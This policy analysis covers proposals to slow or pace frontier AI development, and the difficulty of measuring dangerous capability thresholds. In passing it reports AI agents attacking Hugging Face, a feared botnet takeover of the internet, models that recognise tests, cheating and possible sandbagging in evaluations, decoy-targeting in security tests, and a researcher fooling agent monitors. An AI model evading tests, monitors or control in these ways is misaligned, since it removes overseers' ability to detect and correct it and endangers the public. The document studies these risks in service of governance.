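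By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, though none of the three was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's, because a country that can make its own advanced chips has no need to smuggle them. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but Eastland reports that negotiators softened it to allow servicing with US permission.

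## The case for slowing or halting development by common rule

Export controls and state disclosure laws do not limit how fast an American company may build stronger models, and the company's own policy lets it decide when to stop. Supporters of a common rule on the pace of development worry that AI will therefore improve faster than people can learn to control it.

Suppose researchers need 18 months to find a reliable way to tell whether a model is concealing its aims, and a model that could do great harm by concealing them is 12 months away. Disclosure might alert the public to the six-month gap, but closing it requires speeding up the safety research or delaying the model.

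80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that when one company holds back, its rivals can use the time to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Each company may therefore refuse to slow down first, even if it would prefer a general slowdown to a race. A law that made them all wait would spare the cautious ones this disadvantage, just as a law that made them all spend on safeguards would.

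Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support a slowdown only recently. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now deceive people and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers could study those behaviours directly if they had more time. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

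Two developments convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

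### Slowdowns, conditional halts and unconditional halts

Under a slowdown, developers keep building stronger models but finish them later. A rule might, for example, make them wait between models or use less of their computing power for research.

A conditional halt would hold every developer to the kind of pause rule that some companies have set for themselves, so work would resume once safeguards were adequate.

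An unconditional halt applies regardless of what a model can do or how good its developer's safeguards are. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a temporary halt while the government prepares rules under which training could resume. The bill from Representative Casar and Senator Sanders would make its ban permanent. Under either proposal, people could keep using existing models.

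Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that halting AI progress and later resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, which is speeding up or slowing down development depending on how well security and institutions are coping. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

### Amodei's proposals

The September essay set out three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei turned the domestic part into five principles for federal law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

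Under the first principle, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it started training the model or deployed it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. An assessment before training can only be a forecast, because the model doesn't exist yet, but it would make the company plan its safeguards before spending money on training.

Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. This power goes well beyond the state laws, which don't allow the government to stop internal use. However, Amodei's wording seems to leave the burden of proof with the government, which makes his proposal weaker than a licensing system.

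Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. Amodei considers them essential for checking whether companies keep any promise about pace. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could set how much access evaluators get and what they may publish.

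The fourth principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. An agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use the time to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

The fifth principle would control the pace of frontier development more generally, through compute limits or capability thresholds. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He would keep developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

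### How much time a waiting period buys

During a waiting period, a company can continue research with its previous model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20 per cent faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, they would do the work that takes 50 days (60 ÷ 1.2) with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 10 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delay is 30 days. The delay is therefore longest when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when a slowdown matters most.

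Two analyses estimate the total effect over several generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates of when AI could automate different kinds of work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much such a waiting period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

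| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the proposed wait would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei's case for pacing depends on gaining a year or two. He allows for a longer wait, and would probably need one to gain that much time.

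Lifland's estimate also assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make ten small improvements without triggering a wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Someone also has to check that the company isn't secretly using the new model for research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors cannot do this unless they know how the company uses all its computing power. If they watched only 90 per cent of its chips, the company could run the forbidden research on the rest.

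### Capability thresholds or compute caps

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes the two versions of the fifth principle. A law could limit the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models that reach certain capability thresholds unless adequate safeguards are in place. Amodei prefers the second version, in which a regulatory agency would set the thresholds.

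In an earlier policy framework, Anthropic gave a reason for moving from compute to capabilities when deciding which developers a law should cover. Dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time, as The Decoder reports, so a rule based on compute will become less accurate. The same argument applies to a fixed cap on training runs. Capability thresholds also match Amodei's description of pacing as giving companies time to align and safeguard their models. Under such thresholds, a developer with good safeguards could continue, whereas a cap would slow it as much as a careless rival.

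The argument about efficiency is much weaker against a cap on a company's research, however, because such a cap doesn't depend on identifying the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A rule would then limit the share they use to make models more capable. In one example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. The cap would also slow efficiency gains, because developers need computing power to test new training methods.

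Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly accelerate progress. They think a year is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable system in place.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that stop a developer only when it cannot make a convincing argument that its model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. Suppose a regulator tests models every three months and sets the threshold for stopping three months of progress below the danger point. If AI starts to advance twice as fast, a model could pass the danger point halfway between tests.

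He also thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to keep developing AI dangerously, with official approval.

The AI Futures Project had earlier said that its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors. This is consistent with Westover's position, because the project also warned that such a system would need preparation and might be hard to run well. Its illustrative limit, which it called enormously high, was about a 1 per cent chance a month that a company would cause an irreversible AI takeover. It chose the figure as an example of what the US might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that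 at least one would cause a takeover within 17 months would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁷).

Amodei's preference makes sense for a specific danger that testers can check for fairly directly, such as help with making a known pathogen. It is less convincing for recursive self-improvement, where the models and the methods for judging them change together. A cap on research compute would be a better main rule there, because auditors could enforce it without first agreeing on how dangerous a model was. The government could still block any model that failed its tests.

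### OpenAI's proposal and the employees' letter

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the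 frontier* that such measures have drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

This limit is more restrictive than Amodei's plan in one respect. OpenAI argues that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so better alignment would not by itself justify removing the limit. Amodei believes the problem can be solved by building AI carefully enough.

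But OpenAI leaves most of the enforcement open. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI says the standards will inevitably require some judgement, but it doesn't say whose. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each company adopt common limits and not cross one until its own ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. Without a law, these limits would still be company policies, and any company could withdraw from them.

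In July 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of the frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technology and governance methods for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They asked for the ability to control the pace, not for a particular speed, so people who disagreed about when or whether to slow down could sign. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders think the companies need outside help, but much weaker evidence that they support any of the rules proposed since.

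### Proposals for a longer slowdown

Lifland believes getting the risk very low will require many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

The AI Futures Project describes several ways the US alone could control the pace of AI development. A temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. A later rule might require 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for new capabilities. Companies would have to publish most of the safety research, so one that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors. Another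 option would forbid companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, goes much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the US and China forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ FLOP cap is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 36 times as much compute as the cap allows.

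The draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep the hardware in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stayed just below the limit could not quickly complete a forbidden training run in secret. However, 16 chips fit into two servers, so inspectors would have to find a very large number of small installations.

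Better training methods would gradually make the FLOP limit ineffective, so the draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without using chips that inspectors could count. Enforcing it would require interviews, protection for whistleblowers and considerable intrusion into scientific work. The treaty's supporters accept these burdens because they think one developer's success could be fatal to everyone.

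In June 2026, Anthropic itself suggested a similar global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. It offered few specifics, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Amodei still opposes a pause, citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely. A treaty that bound China would address the first reason but not the other two.

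### Objections

Antitrust law may prevent companies from arranging a slowdown among themselves. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, since customers may then pay more for less. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models could look like such a limit, even if both companies were motivated by safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

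*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who also pause. The paper considers four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. The legal requirement largely avoids antitrust problems, because each company would be obeying a statute, not an agreement with its rivals. A company could also announce its own limit without an agreement, but it would have no assurance that others would follow.

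Critics also think a common rule would favour the companies that helped to write it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks only large laboratories can afford the necessary lawyers and would shut other companies out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators.

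A rule limited to the frontier would spare most start-ups. Anthropic's earlier framework, for instance, would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For companies above these thresholds, the effect would depend on the rule. If one company has ten times as much computing power as another and both may use 15 per cent of it for research, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leader more than those catching up. People worried about favouring incumbents therefore have more reason to oppose a percentage cap than a waiting period.

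A more serious objection is that if the US slows down and China doesn't, Chinese developers might reach the most dangerous capabilities first, with no American rule to restrain them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the output of American models and adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, so they have less to copy when American companies slow down. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely.

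Giving up computing power may also reduce the lead less than it seems, because each further gain in capability requires several times more compute. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its compute loses log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step. These arguments make a good case for a slowdown of several months, and perhaps about a year. They don't support a five-year halt by the US alone, which is why people who think safety will take that long consider a treaty so important.

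Another danger is a sudden jump in capabilities when a halt ends. Suppose a treaty caps training for three years while training efficiency triples and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. A developer could then get 27 times as much from each FLOP and use 8 times as many chips, so its effective compute could rise 216-fold. The world might go through several generations of AI in a few months, with little chance to study each one.

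A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting research and chip production as well as training, and by raising the cap in stages. None of these measures would help if the treaty collapsed. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" so that no country would be left with a large stock of unused compute to race with. A domestic slowdown carries less of this risk, because it would probably be shorter and companies could use their chips to serve customers in the meantime. But companies could still prepare data for later training, and human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

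A regulator with the power to stop AI development could abuse that power. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does want a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, so the complaint isn't quite fair, but officials would still have discretion within that process. Lifland thinks contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable with the current science, but still prefers them to letting companies judge their own risks.

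Compute caps are also harder for officials to abuse. If every frontier company may use up to 15 per cent of its compute for research, an official has little room to punish a company that the president dislikes. A finding that a company's safety case is unconvincing would be much easier to manipulate and harder to disprove. The drawback of the simpler rule is that it treats careful and reckless companies alike.

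### Adoption up to December 2026

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. No American law yet requires other companies to do the same. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's limits depend on standards and tests that don't exist yet, and that existing laws in California, New York and the EU don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

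The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 members of the House. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. But President Trump strongly opposes pacing AI development and binding regulation. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Public opinion may help, since four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Congress could also attach narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights, to bills it has to pass anyway.

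The main international step so far is an agreement to talk. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, which could help prevent one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The agreement doesn't commit either government to slow down. One that did would require both sides to accept checks on their computing power, which neither has yet done.

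## Can dangerous capabilities be recognised in time?

A capability threshold, whether in law or company policy, protects people only if someone recognises the dangerous ability before it does harm. If the tests miss the ability, even a regulator with the power to block a release will let the model through. Compute thresholds don't depend on these tests, because a developer can estimate FLOP before training starts, but efficiency gains make any fixed number a worse guide to capability each year.

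The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) saw the limits of current tests as an obstacle to setting and checking capability thresholds. Most thought a company that crosses a threshold should announce it, but they did not agree on what else the company should do.

### How a test can mislead

Testers may miss some of what a model can do, because its performance depends on the prompts, tools and further training it gets. OpenAI has published scores for its base models, which have only been pre-trained. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pre-training and from models that reason before answering. If he is right, nobody testing GPT-4 in 2023 could have measured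 what developers would eventually get out of a similar base model.

A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this during testing. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence in its results. Both checks relied on OpenAI to share the reasoning and answer truthfully.

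A second problem is saturation, when models score so highly that a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the model is safely below a higher one.

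Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In one experiment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and added decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be, but Astra might also have left the decoys alone because it recognised them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of tests and current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

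Finally, success on a test may not predict harm in the world. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) discuss a test in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. They consider it the best public proxy for autonomous hacking ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. For example, the test gives every model the same way into the network, which a criminal would have to find.

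The number of steps also makes progress hard to foresee. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, the whole attack works about 3 per cent of the time at 90 per cent per step, 19 per cent at 95 per cent, and 72 per cent at 99 per cent. Tests of individual steps would therefore show only a small improvement even as the complete attack went from rarely working to usually working.

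### How companies acted under uncertainty

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold for help with weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic has since made its precaution permanent by committing, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to maintain or improve the same protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who gets exemptions from them.

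In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

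OpenAI applied stricter controls while it was still unsure. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra, paused work that did not meet that standard, and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

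On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

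This evidence is much better than a benchmark score because the attacks worked on real software. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples involve only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but another company could have argued from the same wording that its model had not yet qualified.

Precaution makes the threshold easier to apply because the company needs safeguards whenever it can't prove that a model is safe, even if it can't prove that the model is dangerous. As models improve, the company will probably become unable to prove that any new model is safe, and the safeguard will become a standing requirement. This is a good outcome for weapons filters, because the company pays for them only somewhat earlier than necessary and nobody needs to know exactly when a model crossed the threshold.

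This approach works much less well if adequate safeguards don't exist or cost too much. The company must then stop because of a doubt, and it has a strong reason to demand better evidence first. Precaution also can't help with a danger that nobody suspects. Pachocki expects OpenAI's next models to have new "transformative capabilities" and concedes that the company may not be testing for them.

### The rewriting of the AI research threshold

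Automated AI research is the clearest example of a capability threshold that is hard to measure. Anthropic has had a threshold for it since October 2024, and the company's changelog records how often that threshold has changed.

| Version | Date | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic split the threshold in two: full automation of entry-level research, and a dramatic acceleration of progress |
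| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic changed how it would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic ruled out cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing |

A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that even greater acceleration will follow.

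In its July revision, Anthropic settled a question the earlier wording had left open, which was whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the supply of chips grows more slowly, which would halve the rate of progress, but AI tools double it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might simply continue. The decision is reasonable, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it came 15 months after version 2.1, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

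In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on a benchmark index that Anthropic maintains, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. The threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges, so the assessment can't establish whether Anthropic was above or below it.

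Other measures give very different impressions. In informal polls and interviews reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The share was 26 per cent in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic was therefore clearly below the threshold for replacing its researchers, but it remained unclear whether it had met the acceleration test.

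In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A rule with a single cut-off at 2 would treat 1.97 and 2 differently, even though the difference has no practical importance for safety.

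In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion days later. A better rule would increase the required safeguards gradually, for example at 1.3, 1.6 and 2 times the old pace, so that an error of 0.1 would matter less. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible.

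OpenAI's equivalent threshold is no clearer. It depends on how quickly the company achieves a "generational improvement" and on whether that pace lasts for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation or said how many months. The post adds that even the best-measured trend, for pre-training efficiency, has a threefold range of uncertainty, so a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be hard to detect.

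### What common thresholds would require

Companies also define dangerous abilities in incompatible ways. Anterola and colleagues compare how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat cyber abilities. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm is expected compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. As a result, two companies can both claim to follow their policies while one applies much weaker safeguards, and the stricter company comes under pressure to relax its own.

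The paper proposes a common minimum for all companies, with a shared way of measuring it. For cyber and biological misuse, the measure would be expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, if a type of attack is attempted 1,000 times a year, succeeds 2 per cent of the time and causes $5 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model increases the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected harm rises to $300 million, an increase of $200 million. The next step is to adjust this added harm for the way the company releases the model. If restricting it to trusted users cut the added harm by 90 per cent, $20 million would remain, while publishing the weights could push the figure above $200 million. Under this method, a regulator could demand different safeguards for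 the same model depending on who can use it.

The method needs data that mostly don't exist yet. The paper uses an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's yearly cyber damage, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that increased cyber damage by 1 per cent would add $5 billion a year on the first figure and $166 million on the second. The authors chose the success rates and release adjustments themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

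For AI research, they would measure the normal rate of progress and look for a break in the trend. They think this already covers the language of all three companies. METR's results suggest that agreeing on the wording would not be enough, because the answer depends so much on which models and dates the analyst includes. The companies would have to set the index, the baseline period and how to treat uncertainty in advance. An outside body would also need access to their data and, eventually, the power to enforce the result.

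### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. A developer calculates it by running a base model on text that was not in its training data and recording the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(probability) across the tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

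Free Press Journal reports that the scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers could apply a limit tied to this score without first identifying every dangerous ability, which would be a practical advantage over most capability tests.

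Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress after pre-training, especially from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, so as models approach it, ever smaller improvements may represent ever larger gains in ability.

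The third weakness seems the most serious. A limit set at GPT-4's score would have barely detected the improvements up to GPT-5.2. The first weakness is easier to fix. Models divide text into tokens differently, and one that uses more tokens for the same passage can get a lower score per token without predicting the passage any better. Scoring per byte of text would remove this difference, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested. Microsoft has already published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, according to thezvi, but could do so only because OpenAI shared its test data and the two companies divide text in the same way.

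Perplexity could be a useful early warning as one of several measures, but it can't identify a particular danger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also doesn't specify how to measure the progress in monitoring that would let developers pass the limit, or who would verify it.

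### Who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold

At present, a company that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product, spend more on security or admit to investors that its technology is dangerous. If it waits, it keeps the revenue, while other people bear most of the risk. An honest executive faced with an estimate of 1.97 can easily find reasons to wait for more data.

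A company can also make a declaration less demanding by changing what it requires. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standards, Anthropic dropped the security standard's requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from users getting round the filters. This may well be correct, but the company that had to meet the standard had also set it and changed it.

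Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic declared in 2026 that their models had crossed major thresholds, so the incentive to stay silent isn't overwhelming. A company may fear legal trouble if it conceals a danger, and claiming that its model can break into well-defended systems is also good advertising. OpenAI also had less to lose from its declaration on Astra than it might have, because the same announcement said that the safeguards were good enough for release. The August warning is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI accepted burdens and delays without knowing whether they were necessary.

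Independent evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest. METR already has considerable access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the autumn assessment for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately.

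Outside reviewers find problems in companies' risk assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

But Anthropic decided whether to invite METR and what METR could publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A government body with its own access could examine the redacted evidence without publishing it.

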